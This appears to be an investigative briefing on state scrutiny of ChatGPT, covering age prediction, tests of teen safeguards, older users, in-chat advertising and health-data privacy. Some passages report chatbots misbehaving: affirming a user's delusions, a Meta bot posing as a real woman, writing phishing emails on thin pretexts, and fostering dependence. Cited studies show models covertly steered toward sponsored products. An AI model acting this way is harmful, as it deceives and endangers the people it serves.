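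Such a system can mistake a teenager for an adult (a miss) or an adult for a teenager (a false alarm). Unless OpenAI improves the model, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Suppose the model scores each account from 0 to 100 for how likely its owner is to be under 18, and OpenAI restricts every account above 50. Lowering the cutoff to 30 would restrict more teenagers but also more adults.

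The only public figure for how often OpenAI's system mistakes minors for adults comes from the Wall Street Journal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which retells the Journal's report, the rate was about 12% at one point, while around 100 million minors used ChatGPT every week. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* gives the same numbers, also from the Journal. OpenAI told the newspaper that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

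Multiplying the two numbers gives 12 million unprotected minors a week. This is probably too high, because teenagers who give their real age get the protections whatever the model predicts. The table therefore also shows the result if 60% of minors give their real age and only the other 40 million depend on age prediction. The 60% and the two lower miss rates are illustrative assumptions.

| Miss rate | Unprotected if all 100 million depend on prediction | Unprotected if 40 million do |
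|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12 million | 4.8 million |
| 5% | 5 million | 2 million |
| 1% | 1 million | 400,000 |

Even a very good system for identifying minors would leave hundreds of thousands of them with the adult version. It would also restrict some adults by mistake. If ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and the system mistakes 3% of them for minors, 27 million adults would get the teenage version.

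The 12% figure could also understate how often OpenAI misses teenagers who lied about their age, the group that matters most here. To measure misses, OpenAI needs accounts whose owners' real ages it knows, and the easiest to find belong to teenagers who gave their age honestly. Those who lied may behave differently or know how to avoid looking young. Investigators should ask which accounts OpenAI used for the measurement and what the miss rate was for minors registered as adults.

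They should also ask who chose the cutoff, because OpenAI hears much more about false alarms than about misses. Adults complained when they were put in the teenage version, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions if the company asked for a selfie. A 15-year-old with an adult account has no reason to complain. A company that responded only to complaints would gradually move the cutoff so that more minors were treated as adults.

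In January, OpenAI promised that when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, "we default to a safer experience". The institute's testers checked this with several new accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days and more than 160 chats, they sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version or asked for proof of age.

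A week is short for a system that partly relies on long-term behavior, so the test doesn't show that age prediction never works. The complaints from adults that TechRadar reported suggest that it does move some accounts out of the adult version. But the test result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise, because a new account is a clear case of incomplete information, and these accounts kept the adult version even after their users said they were 13. OpenAI doesn't repeat the promise in its current help article, where it says instead that age prediction "is not perfect".

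### What the testers found in October 2026

The institute tested ChatGPT from 13 July to 17 August 2026 and from 25 August to 28 September to compare teenage accounts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them after the launch. The institute concluded that ChatGPT posed an "unacceptable risk" to everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the protections worked.

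This comparison is much more useful than a single test. But as the institute acknowledges, OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so ChatGPT for Teens didn't necessarily cause the differences. The institute also didn't measure how often its testers agreed when scoring answers.

The most worrying result was that no parent's account received an alert when testers posed as teenagers in crisis. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and played four teenagers. One was suicidal, one was injuring herself and two had eating disorders. The testers stated the danger explicitly from the first few exchanges, and the conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

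Alerts did arrive on two linked accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, one account received two alerts, the first three hours after the first crisis-level message and the second three days after it. After the launch, the other account received one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of the testing on that subject. Neither alert included the time of the conversation, and OpenAI sent no more alerts although the testers continued to raise both subjects.

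The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI offered another explanation, telling the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It also said that most of the testing might have ended before the controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute answered that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, but it didn't publish how many.

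OpenAI's objection weakens the institute's conclusion, because accounts used for weeks had also been linked for weeks, and four alerts are too few to show whether the length of use or the length of linking mattered. But OpenAI added the three-hour delay to its help article only after reviewing the institute's draft. Before then, a parent who linked accounts on the evening they became worried would not have known that the alerts were still inactive. The delay also can't explain the missing alerts on accounts linked for longer.

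Investigators could quickly learn from OpenAI's records of those conversations whether the software missed the messages, or flagged them and a reviewer decided not to contact the parent. The answer would help them decide whether to look next at how OpenAI tested the software before launch or at the instructions it gave reviewers.

The institute also studied what ChatGPT told teenagers in distress. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that warranted outside help, and testers checked what each answer included.

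| What the answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six answers out of 201 and could easily be chance. The decline in answers naming a hotline is harder to dismiss, especially as it was concentrated in a few subjects. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of its answers to depression prompts before the launch and in 3% afterward. For suicide and self-harm, the share fell from 88% to 77%. For substance use, it rose from 4% to 58%.

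Leaving out a hotline is not always a mistake, since a 13-year-old who feels low may get more help from a worried parent than from a phone number. The institute's clinicians also judged much of the advice sound. ChatGPT refused to set a minimum calorie count for a girl who was restricting her food, refused to help her hide a symptom from her mother, and correctly recognized signs of physical danger. But after the launch, only 13% of its answers to these prompts contained a question, down from virtually all of them before. The earlier questions often checked whether the teenager was safe. The new answers were about half as long, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth.

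ChatGPT interrupted two of the test conversations to ask for feedback. In one, with a supposed teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, it displayed two answers and asked which one the user preferred. In the other, about an hour into a discussion of disordered eating, it asked for a rating in the App Store. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company trains its models on feedback from users in such a state. Investigators should ask, because a person in a delusion may well prefer the reply that supports it.

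ChatGPT refused romantic and sexual roleplay every time the testers clearly asked for it. It was less consistent about violence. In one case it said it would not act out a scene with a gun, then began acting it out in the next sentence. It also still talked like a friend. When a tester mentioned friends who thought the tester and ChatGPT talked too much, it gave the same reply before and after the launch: "You don't have to stop talking to me." OpenAI's announcement was meant to reassure parents, and many of them would have taken its account of ChatGPT's behavior as a description of the product, though OpenAI can say that it only described how ChatGPT *should* behave.

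The features for managing time and homework were easier to defeat:

- **Study Hours** work by putting "@study" in front of a teenager's message. Once testers deleted it, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it.
- **Homework reminders** appeared in 91% of the tests with Study Mode off, but ChatGPT then completed all 80 assignments anyway. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of them.
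- **Quiet hours** really did block access, unless the teenager changed the time zone on their device.
- **Break reminders** appeared twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in chats with more than 150 messages. Testers who spread almost 400 prompts over several chats in three hours saw none.

OpenAI's help pages accurately say that Study Hours sets when chats *start* in Study Mode, so the states would have a hard time calling that feature deceptive. They would have a stronger case against the break reminders, which OpenAI presented as a way to help teenagers step away from ChatGPT. The reminders seem to track the length of a single chat, and a teenager can spend all evening on ChatGPT in short chats.

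ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. Its harsh verdict on OpenAI does not suggest favoritism, but its campaigning for children's safety could bias it toward harshness. The states would benefit from repeating its most important tests themselves, with accounts linked for at least a day and a record of when each test began.

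### OpenAI's figures on teenage use

In response to concerns about dependence, OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. Laura Zimmerman, who directs youth AI research at Common Sense Media, questioned both statistics in *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), an Associated Press report published by AsiaOne. She said that ChatGPT can do a student's homework in seconds, so even 15 minutes could have a large effect on a teenager's development. She also doubted that OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers.

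Her doubt about age is well founded, because age prediction misses some minors. If OpenAI calculates the figures only from accounts it has identified as belonging to teenagers, it leaves out minors using adult accounts, who may use ChatGPT quite differently.

The nine-in-ten figure is also less informative than it seems. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, published in July 2026, gives it for use "in a single week". A girl who asks one chemistry question that week and talks to ChatGPT about her loneliness every night would apparently count among the nine. The categories are broad too, since "information" could cover a question about almost anything.

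OpenAI's claim about average use could be true even if some teenagers use ChatGPT heavily. If 95 out of 100 teenagers spend 10 minutes a day on it and the other five spend 100 minutes, the average is 14.5 minutes, which fits the claim. The states should ask for the time spent by the heaviest 1% and 5% of teenage users, broken down by topic.

Independent surveys suggest that the emotional role may be larger, but they don't measure ChatGPT itself. Common Sense Media (2025) reported that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, which it defined to include emotional and mental health support. In another of its 2025 surveys, a third of teenagers who used AI companions had at least once chosen one over a person for an important or serious conversation. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* rightly warns against applying that figure to ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot.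 OpenAI could say how common such conversations are among its teenage users.

### Why investigators ask about older people

New York has a financial reason to ask about seniors. Section 349-c of its General Business Law lets a court add up to $10,000 to the ordinary civil penalty for deceptive practices or false advertising when the victim is 65 or older. The court considers whether the business knew or should have known that its conduct was directed at older people, and whether it willfully disregarded their rights. It also considers whether victims lost things such as their home, retirement savings or assets essential to their health, and whether age or illness made them substantially more vulnerable.

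These factors fit a fraudulent roofer better than OpenAI, which sells the same product to nearly everyone. The state would therefore have trouble showing that OpenAI aimed misleading conduct at older people. New York's best chance would probably be evidence that OpenAI knew a particular fault harmed older users more than others and did nothing about it. Advertisements directed at retirees could also help if they contained misleading claims. No public evidence of either has emerged, which may be why the subpoena covers both.

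Fraud is the most obvious danger to older people, although the person using the chatbot is usually the criminal rather than the victim. Americans over 60 reported losing nearly $5 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI. A chatbot can write fluent, persuasive messages for criminals in any language at almost no cost.

In 2025, Reuters journalists and Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, tested six chatbots, including ChatGPT, by asking them to write phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a malicious link. The chatbots sometimes refused, but often complied when given a simple excuse. The team sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11% of the volunteers clicked.

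The experiment shows that AI-written scams can fool older people, but it is poor evidence against OpenAI, because the successful emails came from Meta AI, Grok and Claude. Nobody clicked on the ones ChatGPT wrote. That doesn't show that ChatGPT is safer, since each chatbot contributed only a few emails and the study wasn't designed to compare them. The study also had no younger comparison group, so it can't show whether age made a difference. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out. If that is right, ChatGPT might protect older people on balance, although one successful scam can do more harm than several correct warnings prevent.

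Older people tend to have more illnesses and take more medicines, so health advice that suits a healthy 30-year-old may be dangerous for them. In a case that doctors at the University of Washington published in 2025, a 60-year-old man asked ChatGPT about replacing the salt in his diet and then used sodium bromide for three months. The bromide poisoned him, and he became psychotic and spent three weeks in the hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what advice he had received. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, its answer included bromide, along with a statement that the context mattered.

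Someone who lives alone and sees few people may benefit from a patient chatbot, but also has fewer people around to notice if its flattery encourages a false belief. The best-known victim in this age group, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose death the states cited in their December letter, was using a Meta chatbot rather than one of OpenAI's. He thought it was a real woman and died after an accident on his way to meet it.

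Suzanne Adams's case involves her son's use of ChatGPT, not her own. Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother in their Connecticut home in August 2025 and then killed himself. In December 2025, her estate sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, in California. According to the estate, ChatGPT had confirmed Soelberg's delusions for months, including his belief that his mother was spying on him and had tried to poison him.

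Soelberg had posted videos of many of his conversations online, so there is unusually good evidence of ChatGPT's answers in at least some of them. No court is known to have decided whether those answers led to the killing. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. For the states, the lawsuit matters mainly as evidence about delusions, and it shows that a chatbot's failure can harm someone who never agreed to its terms. It provides almost no evidence about how older people use ChatGPT.

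Even basic figures on older users are scarce and dated. In a survey from early 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 10% of Americans aged 65 or over had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 58% of adults under 30. The figure for older people has probably risen a lot since then. Researchers have tested ChatGPT by posing as teenagers, but none are known to have posed as older users, such as a widower of 80 who is confused about his medication. OpenAI isn't known to offer a version of ChatGPT with special protections for older people.

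The states could fill much of this gap from OpenAI's files. Age prediction only separates users under 18 from adults, but the company also asks users their age at sign-up. It could search the accounts of people who say they are over 65 for the signs of emotional dependence that its researchers already know how to detect, and count how often they complained about scams or bad medical advice.

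## Checking the advertising

"Advertising" in the reported list of subjects could mean what OpenAI tells the public about ChatGPT, or the ads that other companies pay to show in it. The news reports don't specify which, and the subpoena could easily cover both. Consumer protection investigators routinely ask for a company's own marketing, and ChatGPT had been showing ads for four months when New York served its subpoena. In the statement Condon quoted, OpenAI mentioned its ban on advertising that targets children, so it may have expected questions about the ads too.

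### How a state proves deception

To win a deception claim, a state has to show that OpenAI said or omitted something that was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and was material, meaning that it could affect a choice such as whether to subscribe. New York's highest court set out a similar test in a 1995 case about bank accounts, and the Federal Trade Commission's is very close to it. Letitia James wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to mislead anyone.

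A company's silence is deceptive mainly when it alone has information that its customers need. The overall impression counts, so small print may not make up for a misleading headline. A message that OpenAI aims at parents is judged by how a reasonable parent would understand it.

Lawyers often use a survey to answer that question. Suppose 300 parents see a real OpenAI post, and 40% of them conclude that every teenager on ChatGPT gets the protections it describes. Another 300 see the same post without the doubtful phrase, and only 15% conclude the same. The phrase would then account for the 25-point difference. OpenAI's own market research could serve the same purpose, and the company would find it harder to dispute.

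The usual defense is that a claim is puffery, general praise that nobody takes as fact. A café can call its coffee the best in the world, but a claim that it has half the caffeine of a rival's coffee can be measured. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from that state's separate lawsuit, quotes OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission". That is close to calling the coffee the best in the world, and a state would struggle to prove it false without evidence that the company hardly worked on safety.

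### Two of OpenAI's claims

Florida's complaint also quotes more specific claims, such as Altman's promotion of GPT-5 at its release in August 2025 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state's best argument is that a doctorate is a real standard of expertise, and that the rest of OpenAI's marketing encouraged people to take the comparison seriously. One campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, including by diagnosing crop problems. Several posts presented it as a way to manage health care. According to Florida, these ads did not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. Florida also cites an international study that found errors in about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about world events.

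OpenAI's best reply is that nobody takes a metaphor from a product launch literally, and that ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes. It could add that a study of several companies' chatbots answering news questions doesn't measure expertise in science. OpenAI would probably win if the case depended on the slogan alone.

A state would do better to challenge OpenAI's July 2025 claim that, on realistic data science tasks, ChatGPT's agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin". OpenAI couldn't dismiss that as praise and would have to produce the tests behind it. But the claim probably influenced far fewer people.

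OpenAI's marketing to families gives the states more evidence. Florida cites an OpenAI post on LinkedIn whose web address contains the words "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The state's best argument is that a parent would take "by default" to mean that protection starts automatically. But parental controls require linked accounts, and a teenager whom age prediction mistakes for an adult gets the adult version. Automatic protection would matter to almost any parent deciding whether to allow ChatGPT, so the state could easily show that the claim is material.

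OpenAI can answer that "helps" means assistance rather than a guarantee, and that accounts it identifies as teenage automatically get stricter treatment. "Safe" on its own might be puffery, but a claim that a protection is on by default is factual. OpenAI admits on its help pages that age prediction isn't perfect, but few parents would look for a help page after seeing a reassuring post.

Timing could be a bigger problem for the states. The post was online by 1 June 2026, before the Youth AI Safety Institute started the tests that found the worst failures. Investigators would need OpenAI's own figures from that spring, and evidence of what staff knew about those figures when they approved the post.

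### Advertisements inside ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for recipe ideas and sees a grocery delivery ad after the answer. By the end of August, ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 21 October, the company reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and that it was available in 89 countries. The program has grown so much since June that New York may need to request newer records.

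More expensive plans carry no ads. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, free users can also turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and may lose features such as image generation.

Ads in ChatGPT normally appear below an answer, with a label. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. In September, *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", business-sponsored chatbots that a user can talk to after clicking the business's ad. A user who goes straight from ChatGPT to a Sponsored Agent may forget that the new chatbot represents a seller.

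OpenAI chooses the ads by auction. Its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 for campaigns that pay by the click. Advertisers can also describe the conversations they think their products suit. The auction is "relevance-weighted", so the highest bidder doesn't always win, and "second-price", so the winner pays only what it needed to beat the runner-up.

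OpenAI has not published its formula for ranking ads, but the standard one multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Suppose someone asks about a hiking trip. A sneaker shop bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, for a score of 2.0. A bootmaker bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, for a score of 2.4. The bootmaker wins and pays $2.50 per click, the bid at which its score would have matched the sneaker shop's.

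Software has to read the conversation to judge which ads are relevant. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that infers what the user wants from several messages. The system also considers the user's general location and language. If ad personalization is on, it can use past chats, memories and reactions to earlier ads. Users can turn personalization off and still see ads based on the current chat. OpenAI launched ads in most of Europe without personalization, so it can evidently run them without using ChatGPT's memories of users.

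OpenAI says that advertisers never see conversations and receive only totals such as views and clicks. But advertisers can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs to target matching ChatGPT users, according to a 404 Media test summarized in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). OpenAI replied that advertisers can't target a list with fewer than 25,000 matches or see who matched, and that it usually deletes the uploaded files within 24 hours.

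Those limits make it hard to single out one person. Still, OpenAI's help page lists the user signals behind its ads, and the list omits information that advertisers upload. A state could call that omission misleading. OpenAI could respond that the same page mentions advertisers' "targeting selections", though few users would guess what that covers.

### The limits OpenAI has set

A state would probably base a case about the ads on OpenAI's own promises, because a 1996 federal law largely protects online services from liability for content that others supply, including many false claims by advertisers.

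The most important promise is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says that ads run on systems separate from the chat model, and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter a reply. This promise is probably material, because people who dislike the idea of a sponsored adviser can use another chatbot. Anthropic, for example, says it will keep its chatbot Claude free of ads, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

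Running ads and answers on separate systems can stop an advertiser from buying a recommendation, but ads could still affect answers indirectly. If OpenAI judged new versions of ChatGPT partly by ad revenue, it might prefer a version that steers conversations toward shopping. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this.

OpenAI says it doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18. This rule fails whenever age prediction misses a minor. OpenAI also allows ads for people who haven't logged in, and says those ads are appropriate for all audiences, so a 12-year-old could see an ad by using ChatGPT without an account. OpenAI's June statement could still be true, because an ad can reach a child without targeting children, but many parents would have understood it to mean that children see no ads.

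OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, bans ads in conversations about a suicide crisis, a sensitive health condition of the user or someone close to them, grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. It also bans ads for gambling, alcohol, dating and political causes. Health and financial companies can advertise only with OpenAI's approval.

OpenAI loosened one of these rules in April 2026, when it stopped automatically blocking ads in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. By August, its practice no longer matched its launch announcement, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. SE Ranking, a search marketing firm, had found ads on 28.69% of the commercial health care prompts it tested, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode.

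Those ads didn't necessarily break the rules, since a question about which electric toothbrush to buy concerns health but doesn't reveal an illness. Still, OpenAI tells users that ads can't appear near "personal health", so a user might not expect one beside a question about treating back pain.

OpenAI's rule against ads in chats that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT could produce evidence that is awkward for the company. To follow the rule, its software has to recognize these chats as they happen. If it can, a state will ask what OpenAI did for those users besides withholding ads. OpenAI could reasonably answer that a rough guess is good enough to skip an ad but not to intervene in someone's life. Its records of the filter's accuracy would show how rough its guesses are.

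### Audits and experiments

The most detailed outside audit is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026 by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races. In more than 127,000 conversations, they collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were "clearly separated" from ChatGPT's answers, which supports OpenAI's promise about how ads would look. This finding can't show whether advertising affected what the answers said.

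Accounts that represented poorer neighborhoods saw more ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, or by about 64% over a gap of $50,000. If accounts from a neighborhood with a median income of $50,000 saw ads in 4% of conversations, those from a $100,000 neighborhood would see them in about 1.5%.

The audit can't explain the difference. Advertisers may have targeted particular areas, the system may have expected more clicks there, or the conversations may have differed. OpenAI's bidding records could distinguish between these explanations. The researchers found no significant difference by race but warned that their sample was too small to rule one out.

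Overall, the audit found about one ad for every 35 conversations. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that SE Ranking tried 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads on 25 to 30% of commercial queries. Much of the gap probably comes from the prompts, since SE Ranking's figure covers only questions from people who might be about to buy something.

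AI Beat's *ChatGPT ad attribution loop* (2026), which summarizes someone else's technical analysis, mentions sports betting ads appearing during a chat about basketball. OpenAI's current rules forbid gambling ads. One second-hand report proves little, but New York could easily check it against the company's records.

Experiments on whether chatbot advertising sways people have mostly studied ads inside the answers, which OpenAI says it doesn't allow. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) studied 179 people using a chatbot that worked personalized product ads into its replies. The participants had trouble noticing the ads and preferred the answers that contained hidden ads.

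The models are easy to steer toward sponsored products. Wu and colleagues tested 23 of them with instructions that gently favored a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that a short request for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models, though few customers would know to ask for one. These results show that a gentle instruction could break OpenAI's promise about answers, but they don't show that OpenAI gives ChatGPT such instructions.

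None of these experiments measured how people react to ChatGPT's actual ads. Investigators could commission an experiment that does, modeled on *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which compared ordinary search results with several kinds of chatbot. One chatbot only listed sponsored products first, while others tried to sell them, either openly with a label or covertly. The study recorded whether people chose a sponsored product and whether they noticed any bias.

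OpenAI has probably tested its own ad formats too. The states should ask whether it measured how many users recognized the ads as ads, as well as how many clicked on them. *LLMAdBench* (2026) has people separately judge an ad's visibility, its trustworthiness and how smoothly it fits the answer. An ad that fits smoothly may also be hard to notice. If OpenAI rejected a more visible label because it reduced clicks, that decision would be strong evidence for a state.

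### Records that would test the rules

Outsiders can see the ads, but they can't see what the system read before choosing them or how many it blocked. The states could test OpenAI's main promises with these records:

| OpenAI's promise | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| Ads don't influence answers | The information the chat model receives with each message; how often answers recommend a company before and after it starts advertising; any use of ad revenue in decisions about new models |
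| No ads for accounts identified as under 18 | Ads shown to accounts after OpenAI had identified them as teenage, and ads shown to the same accounts before that |
| No ads in sensitive conversations | Ads shown in chats that OpenAI's safety software flagged for self-harm or distress |
| Users control personalization | The data the ad system used for people who had turned personalization off |
| No ads from banned categories | User complaints, removed ads and the reviews OpenAI promises to carry out after an incident |

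A random sample of ads could easily miss rare failures, so investigators should test the rule about sensitive conversations by starting with chats that OpenAI's safety software flagged. Those chats would not include any crisis the software missed, so someone would also need to read a sample of unflagged chats.

Outside companies may also soon hold useful evidence. In October, OpenAI said it was developing pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, which check where ads appear, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). These firms mainly protect advertisers from embarrassment, but that sometimes protects users too. For example, the announcement names WeightWatchers as an advertiser, and neither the company nor the user would benefit if its ad appeared in a conversation about an eating disorder.

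The states should also ask why OpenAI loosened its rule on medical, legal and financial advice in April. OpenAI calls the change "a more precise approach", and tests showing that the old rule mostly blocked harmless questions would support that description. If OpenAI made the change only for the expected revenue, that would undermine its claim that it puts users' trust before revenue.

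## Tracing personal and health data

The reported list of subjects names consumer data and health data separately, but in ChatGPT they are hard to tell apart. Someone who asks about a symptom gives OpenAI health information along with a name, an email address and a rough location. A hospital with the same facts would have to follow the federal health privacy law, but that law usually doesn't bind OpenAI, so the states would have to rely on the company's own promises and a handful of state laws. Those promises are fairly strong for medical records that people connect to ChatGPT, but weaker for what they type into it.

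### One question, from typing to deletion

A woman in Seattle with a free account might ask ChatGPT whether she can stop taking her antidepressant. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* of 18 May 2026, the version in force when New York served its subpoena, the company collects her question and any file she uploads with it. It also has her date of birth, her IP address, the type of device she used, the time and her general location. Even if she never types her name, OpenAI can link the question to her account.

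OpenAI keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, and may use it to train its models unless the user has opted out. Many people never open the settings menu. The states will probably want to know what share of users have opted out, and what OpenAI told users about training when they signed up.

Other people may see the conversation too. OpenAI monitors content for abuse and shares data with vendors that provide hosting, customer support and safety services. It may also give information to government authorities, industry peers or other third parties for reasons including a legal obligation or its own judgment that a user broke its terms. A court can also order access, as the copyright case showed.

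If memory is on, ChatGPT may save that a user takes an antidepressant and use it months later, when she asks about insomnia or a long flight. This can improve the answers, but the fact is now stored outside the original conversation, so to remove it she has to delete the saved memory as well as the chat.

When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days unless it needs to keep the content for legal, security or safety reasons. If the user had allowed training, OpenAI may already have stripped the text of identifying details and separated it from the account, in which case deleting the chat doesn't remove that text. A short question about an antidepressant probably wouldn't identify its writer, but a long account of a rare disease, a divorce and a job in a small town might still do so. OpenAI promises not to try to reidentify such data unless the law requires it.

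OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed 739,248 (98%) at least in part. These figures don't show how much data OpenAI deleted for each request. Investigators could check by adding an invented medical history to test accounts, deleting it, and requiring OpenAI to search its systems for it 31 days later.

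A temporary chat is the most private option for an ordinary user. OpenAI doesn't train on it or create memories from it, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*.

If the woman asks the same question through her employer's ChatGPT account, OpenAI's contract with the employer governs what she writes instead of the consumer privacy policy, and OpenAI doesn't train on it by default. But the account's administrators may be able to read it, so a manager might learn that she takes an antidepressant. Even if she opens a personal account with her work email address, OpenAI may tell her employer that the account exists.

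OpenAI has since revised its consumer privacy policy. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, describes a version effective 10 September 2026 in *OpenAI privacy policy*. The states will need every version shown to users.

### Connecting medical records to ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, at first for a small group of users with a waitlist for everyone else, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). People could use it to upload medical records and connect apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. Its chats, files and memories stayed separate from the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI said it gave health conversations extra encryption and didn't use them to train its foundation models, the large models behind ChatGPT.

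The company removed much of that separation six months later. Among people who had access, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the special space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), dated 23 July. The new version lets ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, for example to avoid suggesting a restaurant that would be risky for someone with an allergy. Chats from the January version remain in their own project and keep the old separation.

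OpenAI is now rolling out Health in ChatGPT to users of the free and personal paid plans in the United States, on the web and on iPhones. It launched the feature for adults only, but its current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, explains how parents can turn it off for a linked teenager, so at least some teenagers can apparently use it now.

In January, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT health questions each week, as CIO Africa's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* reported. By July, its figure was more than 300 million. People can ask health questions without connecting their records, and OpenAI didn't say in its July announcement how many had connected them.

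That difference matters because OpenAI's strongest promise covers only connected data. OpenAI says it won't use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target ads, whatever training setting the user has chosen. For other conversations, the user's training setting applies. OpenAI therefore won't train on a conversation in which ChatGPT uses the Seattle woman's connected records, but it may train on one in which she types out the same diagnosis and prescription herself. A user who has heard that OpenAI doesn't train on health data could easily miss this distinction.

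The promise still allows some people to read the data. In its *Health Privacy Notice* of 29 June 2026, OpenAI wrote that a limited number of staff and service providers might access health data to improve the safety of its models, unless the user has opted out. The states could ask how many people have had this access, and whether the term "foundation models" leaves OpenAI free to train smaller models, such as safety filters, on the same data.

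In July, OpenAI told users that ChatGPT would by default ask permission before using their connected records. In September, the default for new connections became the user's setting for all plugins, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed it. Because "Always ask" is a separate option, ChatGPT probably asks many new users for permission less often than OpenAI described in July. OpenAI discloses the new default on its help page, which helps its defense, but the July announcement still describes the old one.

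Getting information back out takes several steps:

| What the user does | What OpenAI deletes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The conversation, within 30 days | Saved memories, text already de-identified for training, and copies kept for legal or safety reasons |
| Deletes a saved memory | That memory | The chat it came from |
| Disconnects medical records | The synced records, within 30 days | Details that appear in chats, and memories based on those chats |

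ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from connected records, but it can create them from a conversation about those records. A lab result discussed in a conversation can therefore stay in ChatGPT's memory after the connection to the records ends.

### Why HIPAA usually doesn't apply

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main federal law on medical privacy. It applies to health care providers, insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and companies that handle patient data on their behalf. It does not cover OpenAI's consumer service, which is none of these. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Axios in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that the country has no general privacy law to cover services that fall outside HIPAA.

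Whether HIPAA protects health information depends on who holds it. The Seattle woman's clinic must protect its record of her prescription. She has a right to a copy and may send it to ChatGPT, but HIPAA doesn't protect the copy she sends. If her doctor enters the same facts into ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate product for medical organizations, HIPAA can apply because OpenAI is then working for the clinic. OpenAI doesn't offer the contract that HIPAA requires for such work for the consumer version.

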